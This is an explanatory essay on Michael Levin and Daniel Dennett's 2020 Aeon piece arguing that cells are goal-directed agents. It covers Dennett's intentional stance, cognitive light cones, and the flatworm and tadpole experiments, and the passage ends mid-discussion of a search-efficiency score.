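# "Cognition all the way down", Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett's essay on cells as agents

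## The essay, its authors and the intentional stance

*Cognition all the way down* is an essay by the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, both of Tufts University. The online magazine Aeon published it in October 2020. Levin and Dennett ask biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents, meaning systems that use information to carry out tasks, starting with self-preservation. They think biologists who describe cells in terms of goals will predict cells' behavior better and try experiments that would otherwise not occur to them. Calling a cell an agent does not imply that it is conscious. The subtitle describes cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)".

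The essay is a magazine piece of about 5,500 words, edited by the philosopher Nigel Warburton. Its case rests partly on biological experiments and partly on a philosophy of mind that Dennett had been developing since 1971. There is also a practical worry behind it. According to a news summary from the same month, *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), Levin and Dennett fear that bioengineers who ignore what cells can do for themselves will try to micromanage them into working organs, and fail.

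Levin directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts and the university's Center for Regenerative and Developmental Biology. He studies how bodies get their shape and how some regain it after injury. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a lost limb wherever along its length it was cut, and the growth stops when the limb is complete. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, pointed out that nobody can define the length of a limb at the level of a single cell, so whatever the cells are building towards must belong to the group. His laboratory looks for part of the explanation in the slowly changing voltage signals that all cells, not just neurons, form and exchange. His team alters those signals to learn how they steer growth.

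Dennett came to the subject from philosophy. He had studied under W. V. Quine at Harvard and Gilbert Ryle at Oxford, and he wanted an account of belief and desire that would cover people, animals and machines alike. His latest book when the essay appeared was *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), on how minds evolved from things that had none. One of its slogans is "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why. A computer can carry out complex calculations without understanding arithmetic, and an animal that lures a predator away from its young may not know why it does so. *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of the book, explains that the reason exists only in the animal's design. Dennett thought this was the normal condition in nature, even among the higher animals. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*,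 he credited Charles Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing with discovering it separately. The idea matters for cells because it allows that something can pursue a goal without knowing that it has one.

### Why biologists distrusted purposes

Teleology is explanation by purposes or goals, as when someone says that the heart is there to pump blood. Biologists kept talking this way, though for much of the twentieth century it embarrassed many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists four reasons the biologist Ernst Mayr gave for distrusting such explanations. They suggested vitalism, the doctrine that living things run on a special force beyond physics and chemistry. They seemed to require a future state to cause a present one. That made them look incompatible with mechanical explanation. They also attributed minds to things that had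 none.

Darwin's theory of natural selection explains why organisms look designed when nobody designed them. Some biologists concluded that nature has no purposes, and others that purpose was now a respectable scientific idea. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" so that his colleagues could describe goal-directed behaviour without seeming to believe that future goals cause present behaviour. Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had already argued in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour, in animals or machines, is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a system registers how far it is from some state and acts to close the gap. This was the beginning of cybernetics, which Levin and Dennett draw on. They write that engineers have had a practical science of goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s and '50s, "without mysticism", and that biologists should catch up.

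They also compare biologists with the behaviourists. Behaviourism was a movement in psychology that dated back to John B. Watson's 1913 manifesto. Its followers held that psychologists should study the outward behaviour of people and animals, not their inner experience. B. F. Skinner later ruled out inner physiological processes as well, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*. In the 1960s cognitive psychologists rebelled and went back to explaining behaviour by what a subject expects, remembers and wants.

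Levin and Dennett say that biologists accepted that people and some animals have minds, but treated the goals of genes, antibodies and cells as figures of speech, useful for teaching but out of place in theory. Biologists did this even though thinking in terms of goals often led them to discoveries. Levin and Dennett call this caution a "straitjacket", and they recall the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser asking Skinner: "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphise people?" The comparison with behaviourism is a little generous to their side, because a psychologist's human subjects, unlike cells, could say what they hoped and feared. The case for cells has to rest on how well attributing goals to them predicts what they do, an approach Dennett developed in his earlier work.

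### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, started from a computer that plays chess. Suppose you are its opponent and want to know its next move.

You could take what Dennett called the physical stance and predict the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy through its circuits. This would work in principle, but in practice it would be "a pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance is mostly useful when something has gone wrong. For example, you don't need to know chess to predict that the computer will do nothing if it isn't plugged in.

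From the design stance, you ignore the hardware and predict the computer's move by following its program's instructions, which works as long as nothing malfunctions. Dennett noted that this already involves purposes of a sort, because describing a design means assigning each part a job. A biologist who predicts what a kidney will do from what kidneys are for is also taking the design stance.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. If you play against one, you can still ask what a good player would do in its place. You assume that the computer works as designed and that the design is a good one. You credit it with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and with information (where the pieces stand, perhaps also your weakness for exchanging knights and bishops). Then you work out the most reasonable move. This is the intentional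 stance. Its predictions are bets, and they fail if the program has a blind spot. The stance rarely singles out one move, but it does shorten the list. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reckoned that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

Dennett thought the word "belief" could be replaced with "information" or "belief-analogue" without changing the result of the calculation. Taking the intentional stance also doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether the machine is conscious. One person can consistently take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

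On this account, the intentional stance should be useful where the other two stances are impractical and there is reason to think a system is well designed, which natural selection provides for living things. Dennett imagined travellers on a distant planet whose inhabitants resemble nothing on Earth. If those creatures evolved, the travellers can estimate what the creatures need and what information would help them get it, and use that to predict their behaviour. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from the human case. The Aeon essay recommends something close to this for cells.

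### Does the chess computer really want to win?

In *True Believers*, Dennett used this method to define what it is to have beliefs and desires. A system has them if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and having them involves nothing more. The chess computer meets this definition, and in a thin sense clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring" do too. Dennett admitted that the list was mixed, with some useful metaphors and perhaps some frauds.

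One worry about the intentional stance is that it might apply to everything. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays. Dennett excluded the lectern because describing it this way gives no predictive power that anyone lacked before. But if a thing stops counting as having beliefs and desires once somebody can predict it by other means, then human beings would stop counting too once a clever enough physicist could predict them. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point with imaginary Martians who can calculate everything people do from the motions of particles.

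Dennett answered that such Martians would be missing something that is really there. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who cannot see what those movements have in common has overlooked a fact about the world. In Dennett's view, we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter.

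Dennett made this more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991). Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. If the picture consists of regular black bars with a few stray dots, you can send a shorter message that gives the rule for the bars and lists the exceptions. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found it. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than sending every dot, and there is no longer a real pattern.

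Dennett returns to the chess computer with an example from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square goes off. In principle, one could build a computer that plays chess out of shapes that move across this grid, using on the order of ten trillion squares. An observer could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to all those squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who guessed that the grid was playing chess could instead work out White's best move. This takes a moment's thought but sometimes gives the wrong answer, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. Dennett argues that the shortcut can reduce the work this much only by exploiting something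 in the grid, and that the chess player is therefore there as a real though noisy pattern.

Critics have called Dennett's position instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs is a tool for making predictions and does not describe anything in the system. Dennett himself had described beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action, a phrase Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a 1981 paper. Stich also discusses Dennett's example of two robots that act just like a woman named Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally produces the same actions with a quite different one. All three are alike from the intentional stance, so saying that Sally believes something gives almost no information about how Sally works.

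*Real Patterns*, published ten years later, answers part of this complaint, since a pattern that people can use to win bets is hardly a fiction. But Dennett also held that two observers might see different patterns in one person's behaviour, disagree even about whether that person will commit suicide, and both predict well over the long run. He thought that no deeper fact would then settle which observer had found the person's real beliefs. He left it to others to decide whether this made him a realist or an instrumentalist, because he thought "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". Thirty years later, Millhouse (2021) still found it unclear how realist the account is.

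The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a friendly critic of Dennett, may have made the most useful contribution to this dispute for cells. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) would allow talk of wants and thoughts only where it unites episodes that have nothing else in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it meets a trace of some chemical, stimulus and response are enough to explain the behaviour, and "it wants food" adds nothing. But if it gets food by many different movements, in response to many different cues, getting food is the only thing those episodes have in common, so the goal helps explain them. Thermostats fail this test, which Bennett counted in its favour. Experimenters can find out whether a given kind of cell passes, which makes this a better question than whether cells "really" have goals.

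### Levin's step beyond brains

Levin had taken up the stance before he and Dennett wrote their essay. In the 2019 paper he described his approach as a kind of intentional stance "generalized beyond brains and behavior". He was writing as part of a field called basal cognition, which studies memory, learning and decision-making in organisms and cells without brains, and how these abilities evolved. Its subjects include bacteria, yeast, plants and the ordinary cells of animal bodies. In a later paper, *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) call the field a leading edge of cognitive science's expansion beyond the brain.

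Dennett had already applied the stance to apple trees, which have no brains. Levin extended it to bodies that are building or repairing themselves, and added a test for the resulting descriptions. He argued that nobody can decide in advance whether a description is literal or merely a metaphor, so biologists should judge it by whether it improves prediction and control in new laboratory cases, compared with the metaphors already in use. He thought that overlooking cognition where it exists harms research as much as seeing it everywhere. He left out consciousness, apart from a few remarks at the end.

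Levin also meant something more definite by "goal" than Dennett needed to. When Dennett says a chess computer wants checkmate, he doesn't commit himself to any particular mechanism inside it. Levin follows the cyberneticists, for whom a system has a goal when it uses feedback to move closer to a set point. The difference matters in the laboratory because an experimenter who hopes to change what a tissue builds by changing its goal needs that goal to have a physical form that instruments or drugs can reach. A successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't identify that form.

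## How the essay argues that cells have goals

Levin and Dennett wrote for a magazine and did not number their premises. Laid out in order, their reasoning has six steps:

1. Biologists' caution about purpose has become a straitjacket, as behaviourism did in psychology.
2. Seeing goals everywhere is a mistake, but so is denying goals to a system that has them.
3. Engineers have had a science of goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s, so talk of goals needs no mysticism.
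4. Natural selection builds such mechanisms without a designer.
5. Agency comes in degrees, so it is wrong to say that humans have real goals and everything else only behaves as if it did.
6. Agents differ in the size of the goals they can pursue, and small agents can combine into larger ones.

Most biologists already accept that feedback can make a mechanism behave purposefully, and that evolution produced the mechanisms in cells. The rest of the argument would stand even if the comparison with behaviourism were unfair. The practical advice depends on the claim that biologists who deny goals overlook ways to predict and control what they study. The claim about degrees matters less in practice, because a biologist could insist that cells only behave as if they had goals and still run every experiment Levin would like to see. Levin and Dennett need the claim about degrees for their stronger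 conclusion that cells literally have goals. Without the last step of the argument, they would have a thesis about single cells but little to say about limbs or faces, which are what Levin works on.

### The ball and the mouse

In a 2023 joint interview with the writer Melanie Challenger, Levin granted that the caution had helped biology. Biologists had great success after they turned away from naive anthropomorphism and looked for mechanisms, and many now fear sliding back. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post from the month the essay appeared, suggested that American biologists may also have been cautious because, after decades of fighting creationists, they wanted to avoid any wording that the public could take for divine guidance.

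Levin and Dennett agree that people can attribute purposes too freely. Newton's laws predict the path of a ball placed at the top of a hill, and asking what the ball wants adds nothing. But those laws are useless for predicting what a mouse would do there, and it would help to know whether the mouse is hungry or has noticed a nearby cat. Refusing to ask such questions is the opposite mistake, which Levin and Dennett call teleophobia. They think it keeps people who are trying to steer a complex system from seeing its "most efficient internal controls or pressure points."

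In his 2019 paper, Levin had called this mistake the "neganthropomorphic fallacy". He classed it as a type 1 error, though statisticians would normally call a failure to detect something that is there a type 2 error. Levin and Dennett are a little more guarded in the joint essay, where they write that thinking of parts of organisms as agents "is risky, but the payoff in insight can be large".

The ball and the mouse are easy cases, and cells fall somewhere between them. The real alternative to talking about a cell's goals is biochemistry, not Newton's laws. In the interview, Levin said that biologists who call themselves reductionists stop at biochemistry rather than going down to "quantum foam", and that nothing in science requires them to stop there. He pointed out that physicists discovered the gas laws only after they gave up tracking every particle and measured properties of the gas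 as a whole.

This is a good argument for studying tissues at a level above their molecules. But Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, doesn't involve goals. A biologist could accept everything Levin said about levels and still look for laws of tissue growth that don't involve goals either. To show that teleophobia hinders research, he and Dennett need cases where asking about goals led to discoveries that other high-level descriptions did not.

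### Mechanisms that make mistakes

Levin describes a goal-seeking system as a feedback loop that psychologists call TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". Dennett offers a way to tell when a system works something like this. A stone can't make a mistake, but if an experimenter can trick a system into doing the wrong thing, the system must be using information, and the kind of trick that works is a clue to the mechanism. With this method, which he calls "behaviourism on steroids", the experimenter still observes only behaviour, but predicts it from what the system has been led to "believe".

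A thermostat can make mistakes too, such as leaving the heating off in a cold room when someone holds a candle under it. According to the essay, a cell differs from a thermostat because the cell looks after itself. A bacterium gets the energy it needs to operate and adjusts to local conditions in ways that improve its prospects. Levin and Dennett include both activities in self-preservation, and a thermostat does neither.

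### The car in the kettle

Natural selection could produce such mechanisms without anyone having planned them. To show how they differ from machines that people design, Levin and Dennett imagine a remote-controlled model car that arrives as hundreds of unlabelled parts with no instructions. You are dexterous enough to build it, but you don't know what goes where. A manual would help only if you could read it. Then you find a slip of paper telling you to put all the parts in a kettle of water, bring it to a low boil and stir. The bubbling water knocks the parts about, tabs slip into their slots, nuts spin onto their bolts, and after a few hours you take out a car that runs.

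Levin and Dennett call this preposterous, but say that something like it happens whenever an organism develops. DNA supplies a parts list and instructions, and millions of moving parts end up correctly attached without an intelligent assembler. They then ask, as a molecular biologist might, "Is this really a problem?" Researchers already understand in detail how ribosomes build proteins and how chaperonins help them fold, and the biologist might expect the same bottom-up work to eventually explain everything that happens in the pot.

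Levin and Dennett think it is useful to treat cells as agents, at least for anyone who wants to build an organ. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* summarises their view that cells "decide" where to go, what signals to release and which other cells to stick to, and that bioengineers who treat them as "dumb bricks" won't know which genes to edit. A builder has to know where each brick goes, but in a body that know-how is spread among the parts. Levin and Dennett attribute it even to the "proofreading enzymes" that correct errors in copied DNA.

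*Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020), published by Mind Matters, a site sympathetic to intelligent design, objected that people had to make the car in Levin and Dennett's story, and asked why anyone should believe that life started by chance. But the story is about how parts come together, not where they came from, and Levin and Dennett attribute the parts to natural selection, which is not chance.

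A better objection is that self-assembly doesn't require agents. Water molecules form a snowflake without a plan, and nobody thinks they are trying to. Cells often reach the usual result even after something has gone wrong, which could justify talk of goals, but the kettle story doesn't include that. The story would better match what impresses Levin about embryos if someone had bent half the bolts and the car had still come out right.

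Levin has since relied less on natural selection to explain where goals come from. In the 2023 interview, he mentioned artificial organisms that his group had made from frog skin. They behave coherently although evolution never selected them for that behaviour, and he asked where their goals come from. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he questioned why mutation and selection should be the only processes that can make minds.

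### Real goals and "as if" goals

Levin and Dennett reject the view that only humans, or only animals with brains, really want anything. They call it "simplistic essentialism" and want a continuum in place of two categories. Dennett came to the idea of a continuum by considering how much people do without thinking about it. On his farm in Maine, he said, he could hold a conversation while his hands picked the right blueberries, as if they were somebody else's hands. An account of his views in The New York Review of Books includes other examples, such as digesting a meal and turning sounds into sentences. If much of human competence works without thought, a cell's lack of understanding isn't enough to show that it lacks goals.

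In his 2019 paper, Levin assumed that every mental capacity evolved from simpler versions of itself. Neurons use ion channels that bacteria already had, and the only sharp difference he saw between networks of neurons and networks of other cells was speed. So he considered it a mistake to think that memory or goal-directedness appeared only with advanced animals.

Gradual evolution makes a sharp boundary between agents and non-agents unlikely, but it doesn't follow that everything along the way has some agency. Day fades into night with no sharp boundary, yet midnight is not partly day. Levin and Dennett accept this in the case of the ball, so they need a way to tell how far along the continuum a given cell is. The passages on degrees of agency don't supply one.

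Levin later proposed ranking systems by what it takes to get them to do what you want, an ordering that Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the "axis of persuadability". You have to rewire a mechanical clock, but you can change a thermostat's set point, train a dog, or argue with a person. Under this scheme, a tissue has a goal if changing its set point works better than rewiring it, which can be tested. But the scheme ranks systems by how people can best control them, and a system might have goals that nobody knows how to influence.

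### From one cell to an animal

Levin and Dennett write that a single cell's goals are "roughly the size of one cell" and that its memory and foresight are limited. Tissues, brains, animals and ant colonies can work towards larger goals.

A cell in a developing kidney keeps its own chemistry within the limits it can survive, which biologists call homeostasis. When some concentration drifts, the cell detects the change and acts to reverse it. This goal concerns one cell and the present moment. Levin calls homeostasis the "atom" from which larger goals grow. Extra biochemical steps between sensing and acting introduce a delay, which can serve as a simple memory. Bacteria use such a memory to travel towards food by responding to how conditions change as they swim.

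The kidney cell also helps to form a tubule of a normal width, whose wall usually has about ten cells in cross-section. When experimenters made the cells enormous, single cells bent around on themselves to form tubules of the same width. As with the axolotl's limb, any target here must belong to the group. Levin thinks cells can share such targets because gap junctions, channels that join neighbouring cells, let electrical signals pass between them. A cell deep in a tissue receives filtered information from the edge, and all the connected cells can respond to it. The constant width is good evidence that the group can reach the same result in two ways, but it doesn't show whether the tissue stores a target width, or where.

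Once the animal has grown up, it may need water and walk to a pool where it drank yesterday, going around a fallen tree to get there. This goal is distant in both space and time, and reaching it takes memory. Levin sees nervous systems as a faster, longer-range version of the signalling that tissues already used. He also connects the series to Dennett's older idea of a mind as a stack of homunculi, or little agents, each simpler than the one above. For Levin, the bottom homunculus is a homeostatic loop, and each one above it pursues goals slightly further away in space and time.

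### The cognitive light cone

Levin measures an agent by the most distant events, in space and time, that it can detect and tries to influence. He calls this boundary its cognitive light cone. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it or be affected by it, since nothing travels faster than light.

Levin draws a cognitive light cone with time on the vertical axis, placing the present in the middle, memory below it and anticipation above. The horizontal axis stands for all three dimensions of space. A tick's cone is tiny because it senses only what is next to it and remembers and anticipates very little. A dog remembers a good deal, but you can't get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. By Levin's rough figures, humans have a memory of about a hundred years, plan decades ahead and sometimes try to change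 things on the scale of the planet. A body's cells and organs also have their own cones, and their goals can conflict.

Levin also uses the cone to restate the difference between the ball and the mouse. The further away an action's causes are, whether in space, in the remembered past or in the expected future, the more we gain by treating the action as a choice rather than the result of a push.

In physics, the speed of light fixes the edge of a light cone exactly. Levin has no such constant for his cones and calls his scheme semi-quantitative. His cones for a tick, a dog and a human are sketches, and he listed filling in the diagrams with behavioural data as future work. A bigger cone also doesn't always mean a more capable agent. *The beginnings of purpose* pointed out that computers would not fit the ranking, since they can more easily take in information from many distant sources than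 use what is immediately around them.

### Cancer as a shrinking self

Levin uses the light cone to explain cancer. A healthy cell in a body exchanges signals with its neighbours and helps to maintain an organ that may far outlive it. If its gap junctions close, it loses contact with the group. Levin argues that its goals then shrink to those of its single-celled ancestors, which were to multiply and move to wherever conditions are best. The cell now treats the rest of the body as its environment and uses it as any organism would.

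Cancer cells' goals also cover a shorter time. Normal cells maintain a body for up to a century, while cancer cells may kill it, and themselves, within a year. Levin calls them "literally short-sighted". He thinks healthy cells serve themselves as much as cancer cells do, but a healthy cell's self is as large as the body. Some cases fall in between, such as teratomas, which are tumours that can contain teeth and hair but are nothing like a working embryo.

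If this account is right, cutting off communication between cells should cause cancer, and restoring it should suppress cancer. Levin cites evidence for both. Plastic barriers placed between cells induce tumours, but the same plastic in powder form does not. In genetically normal tadpoles, experimenters made pigment cells metastatic just by changing the voltage of another group of cells. The opposite change in voltage prevented tumours that human cancer genes would normally cause. Levin hopes that doctors might one day treat some cancers by reconnecting the cells instead of killing them.

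These results are good evidence that signals between cells matter in cancer, and that genetic damage isn't always needed to start it. They are weaker evidence about selves, because a biologist could have made the same prediction by supposing that signals from neighbouring cells hold back growth, without attributing a goal to anything. Levin's explanation might still be more useful if it suggests which signals to restore, but the tadpole results alone don't favour either explanation.

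### No claim that cells feel anything

Levin and Dennett write that agents in their sense "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds". They compare cells to "idiot savants" with remarkable talents but no insight into them. Their wording isn't entirely consistent, because they also say that tissues and organs, along with brains and swarms, "form various kinds of minds". The two statements are compatible if "mind" in the second means only a system that can represent and remember larger goals, whether or not it feels anything.

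That also separates the essay from panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is present in all matter, including electrons. Levin and Dennett make a claim about what systems can do rather than what they experience, and they exclude the ball on the hill. *The beginnings of purpose* predicted that panpsychists would object to drawing a boundary at living things, since physicists also talk about what an electron "wants". The essay's answer is that the laws of physics already predict the electron's behavior well, so attributing wants to it adds nothing.

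On his own, Levin has gone further than the joint essay, with two ideas that do not follow from the six steps. In the closing remarks of the 2019 paper, under the heading "What Does It Feel Like to be a Pancreas?", he wrote that a pancreas might have as much "proto-consciousness" as a simple neural network, though no self-awareness in the human sense. More recently, he told Thought Economics that he thinks cognition came before life, and that life arose as a way of scaling it up.

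### Where to draw moral lines

Challenger ended the 2023 interview by asking what this meant for ethics. Dennett replied, admitting he was being a little flippant, that it rules out sentience as the foundation of morality. "Every living thing is a cognizer," he said, including athlete's foot, and if being a cognizer were the test for what we mustn't interfere with, we would all have to commit suicide.

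The essay moves rather quickly here from sentience to cognition. People who base ethics on sentience care about whether a creature can feel, and Levin and Dennett had been careful to say that a cell can be an agent without feeling anything. Such people could agree that the fungus that causes athlete's foot processes information and still see nothing wrong with killing it. The step was probably easier for Dennett because he thought that once scientists had explained everything a mind does, nothing about consciousness would be left to explain.

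His other point, which doesn't depend on it, was that we shouldn't expect science or philosophy to supply a "clean, bright line" between creatures that deserve compassion and everything else. He said such lines are "always going to be political", with compromises and exceptions. His example was the common octopus, which became an "honorary vertebrate" under British law because octopuses are so clever. He doubted that snails would get the same status.

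Levin agreed that moral responsibility is a spectrum, but he was thinking about creatures that don't exist yet. He expects people to share their homes with beings that are partly evolved and partly engineered, some of them misbehaving "like any good animal does". He said that what we owe them will have to depend on their cognition, because it can't depend on what they are made of or whether they evolved. He didn't say how much concern a given level of cognition would warrant.

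## What the experiments show, and whether talk of goals helped

Levin and Dennett promised biologists better predictions and experiments, so it is fair to judge their approach by laboratory results. In their 2023 interview, Dennett said that his method of tricking a system into mistakes is already standard in cognitive science.

Levin followed with the examples of tadpoles that repair scrambled faces and flatworms that grow a head where a tail should be. Much of the argument in the 2025 sequel depends on a third example, flatworms that adapt to a poison. All three experiments come from Levin's own laboratory.

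### Tadpoles with scrambled faces

As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions, normally in the same way every time. In 2012 Vandenberg and colleagues, working with Levin, disabled a proton pump in frog embryos, which altered the cells' voltage and acidity. Some of the resulting "Picasso tadpoles" had eyes off to the side or nostrils at the back of the head. Levin says that their organs took unusual routes and still produced largely normal frogs, and Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* quotes him calling this "intelligence in action". If genes specified a fixed set of movements, as the regularity of normal development could suggest, the abnormal tadpoles should have become abnormal frogs.

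*Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), by Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, reports that the 2012 study found only some of the defects went away, and that they did so before metamorphosis. Pinet and colleagues, another group at the same Tufts centre, produced facial defects in four other ways. After treatment with the drug thioridazine, more than 60% of tadpoles had severely malformed facial cartilage, but a few developmental stages later only 13% did. With ethanol, the figure fell from 24% to 12%. When the experimenters interfered with a gene needed for making cartilage, the share with any malformation fell from about 80% to 43%. The fourth treatment, the drug ICI 118,551, left at least 90% severely malformed throughout.

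Pinet and colleagues suggested that tadpoles can reshape cartilage but can't make missing pieces from scratch. There must be other limits too. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, gave embryos the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. These tadpoles had misshapen cartilage that they could have reshaped, but their faces stayed wrong or got worse. Their eyes had a normal shape at first and became abnormal later.

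A neighbouring group has confirmed that tadpoles can correct their faces, within limits. The corrections rule out fixed movements and suggest some kind of feedback, which is all Levin's cybernetic definition of a goal requires. They don't show that the tissue stores a picture of the finished face, because each organ might keep moving until the signals from its neighbours are right.

The ivermectin tadpoles show the kind of error Dennett recommended looking for. The drug may have changed the target, or left it alone and disabled the means of reaching it. Talk of goals is compatible with both explanations, so it can't distinguish them. Jones and colleagues looked at genes instead, and found that two genes for tissue-remodelling enzymes, along with a hormone gene that regulates them, became slightly more active only in tadpoles that were recovering.

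### Flatworms with a second head

A planarian is a flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a fragment. If you cut off its head and tail, the trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues kept such trunks in a solution of octanol for the first three days after cutting. Octanol blocks gap junctions, so neighbouring cells can no longer share electrical signals freely. It washes out of the worms within a day. Of nearly 600 trunks, 25% grew a head at each end, 72% looked normal and the remaining few had no eyes.

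The experimenters then cut the worms again in plain water. All 100 of the two-headed worms they recut grew two heads again, as Levin's laboratory had reported in 2010. Surprisingly, 23% of the 155 normal-looking worms they recut also grew two heads, although untreated fragments of that size never do.

The drug had affected these worms too, so Durant and colleagues looked for what it had changed. The head and tail genes they checked were active in the usual places, and the dividing stem cells were where they should be. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the tail end had a voltage like a head's. The team then gave two-headed worms a drug that shifts the voltage the other way. Of 102 worms, 34% grew back with one head and still had one after at least four more rounds of cutting. The same drug reduced the rate of second heads among the normal-looking worms to 1%.

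This is better evidence than the tadpoles provide, because the experimenters shifted the voltage in the direction they thought would restore one head, and the anatomy changed as they predicted. A mutation is also unlikely to explain a change that a brief drug treatment can undo. However, the dye shows only the outermost few layers of cells, and Durant and colleagues expect other mechanisms to be involved as well.

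In the interview, Levin said that a one-headed worm with the altered pattern holds a memory of a two-headed form. The results don't quite fit that description, because about three-quarters of the normal-looking worms grow back with one head, and two pieces of the same worm can turn out differently. If the tissue stores a plan for two heads, it is odd that the plan usually fails. The worm may store something closer to a set of odds. Durant and colleagues mostly measured voltage in worms that went on to grow two heads, so the others could have had a different pattern.

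The octanol studies come from Levin's laboratory, but other drugs also produce extra heads. The review *An insight into planarian regeneration* reports that praziquantel, which acts on calcium channels, does so. Another review, *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, adds drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine. These results make it more believable that the worm's physiology can change its body plan, but they don't confirm that the change lasts.

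### Did anyone need to ask what the worm wanted?

In 2008 molecular geneticists also made two-headed flatworms, by silencing the gene for a protein called beta-catenin. In most animals with a head and a tail, this protein helps embryonic cells become the tail end, so its gene was an obvious one to try in a regenerating worm. The geneticists didn't need to attribute goals to anything.

Levin's group had first reached this result by another route. Nogi and Levin (2005) reasoned that a wound needs information about the other end of the animal. If it receives information that there is a tail there, they wrote, it "can safely assume it must form a head". They proposed that gap junctions carry this information, and blocking them produced worms with two heads. The word "assume" briefly takes the intentional stance, which is a natural way to think about the problem. But the experiment came from the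 idea of a long-range signal, and other biologists had proposed the same role for gap junctions in *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, in 1987. The electrical idea is older still. Durant and colleagues quote the geneticist T. H. Morgan, who suggested early in the twentieth century that differences in electrical potential might determine which end of a fragment grows the head.

I would look for the vocabulary's contribution in the decision to recut the normal-looking worms.

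Biologists usually assume that the treatment didn't work on such animals. Someone who distinguishes a worm's current shape from the shape it will build next has a reason to cut them again, and the group's term for that next shape, "target morphology", makes the distinction easy to draw. Even in this case, the evidence that talk of goals helped is mixed. Durant and colleagues say they asked whether the worms' "control circuits" had changed in a way that was not yet visible. An engineer who thought of the tissue as a switch with two stable positions could have asked the same thing without mentioning goals.

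The genetic work also has gaps. Durant and colleagues note that models built around beta-catenin's signalling pathway don't explain why the second head keeps coming back, or why a change of voltage can get rid of it. The voltage-shifting drug also suppresses the extra heads that silencing beta-catenin would otherwise cause. Biologists therefore have good reason to study voltage, whether or not they find talk of goals useful.

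Talk of goals would deserve more credit if it had predicted which changes last. In another experiment, Levin's laboratory made flatworms grow heads shaped like those of other species by disrupting the electrical connections between cells. Tufts Now's *Biologists induce flatworms to grow heads and brains of other species* (2015) reports that within weeks of growing these heads, the worms remodelled them back to the original shape. One can say that the two-headed worms had a new goal and these worms kept their old one, but only after seeing what happened.

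### Can a single cell learn?

Psychologists have strict tests for learning, so learning is a good place to check whether mental terms apply to cells. The simplest kind is habituation, in which an animal stops responding to something harmless. In an experiment described in Scientific American, Audrey Dussutour put food for slime moulds, which are large single cells, on the far side of a bridge lined with caffeine. The slime moulds avoided the caffeine for days, then crossed, and soon lost their aversion to it. Associative learning requires more, because the subject has to connect one stimulus with another, as Pavlov's dogs did.

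A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues covered a century of attempts to show associative learning in single cells, including bacteria, *Paramecium* and slime moulds. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the review found clear limitations, and at least some of the results did not replicate. The caffeine experiment concerns habituation, which is not associative learning, so it doesn't depend on those results.

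Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and call them "an IQ test for the observer", but they think the other evidence still justifies optimism. They also doubt that a sharp line separates simple learning from cognition, and they warn against holding cells to criteria that psychologists devised for animals with brains. They mention simulated gene networks that show habituation and even Pavlovian conditioning.

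The simulations suggest that cells could learn by association, but not that they do. The remark about observers is more troubling, because if every failed replication can be blamed on the experimenter, no result could be evidence that cells can't learn. Experimenters can still miss an ability by testing for it badly.

### A score for searching

Chis-Ciure and Levin's main response is to stop arguing about words like "learning" and measure something. They describe a task as a search through possible states, with a list of allowed moves, a cost for each move and a goal. Then they compare the organism with a blind search that picks its moves at random:

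K = log₁₀ (cost of the blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

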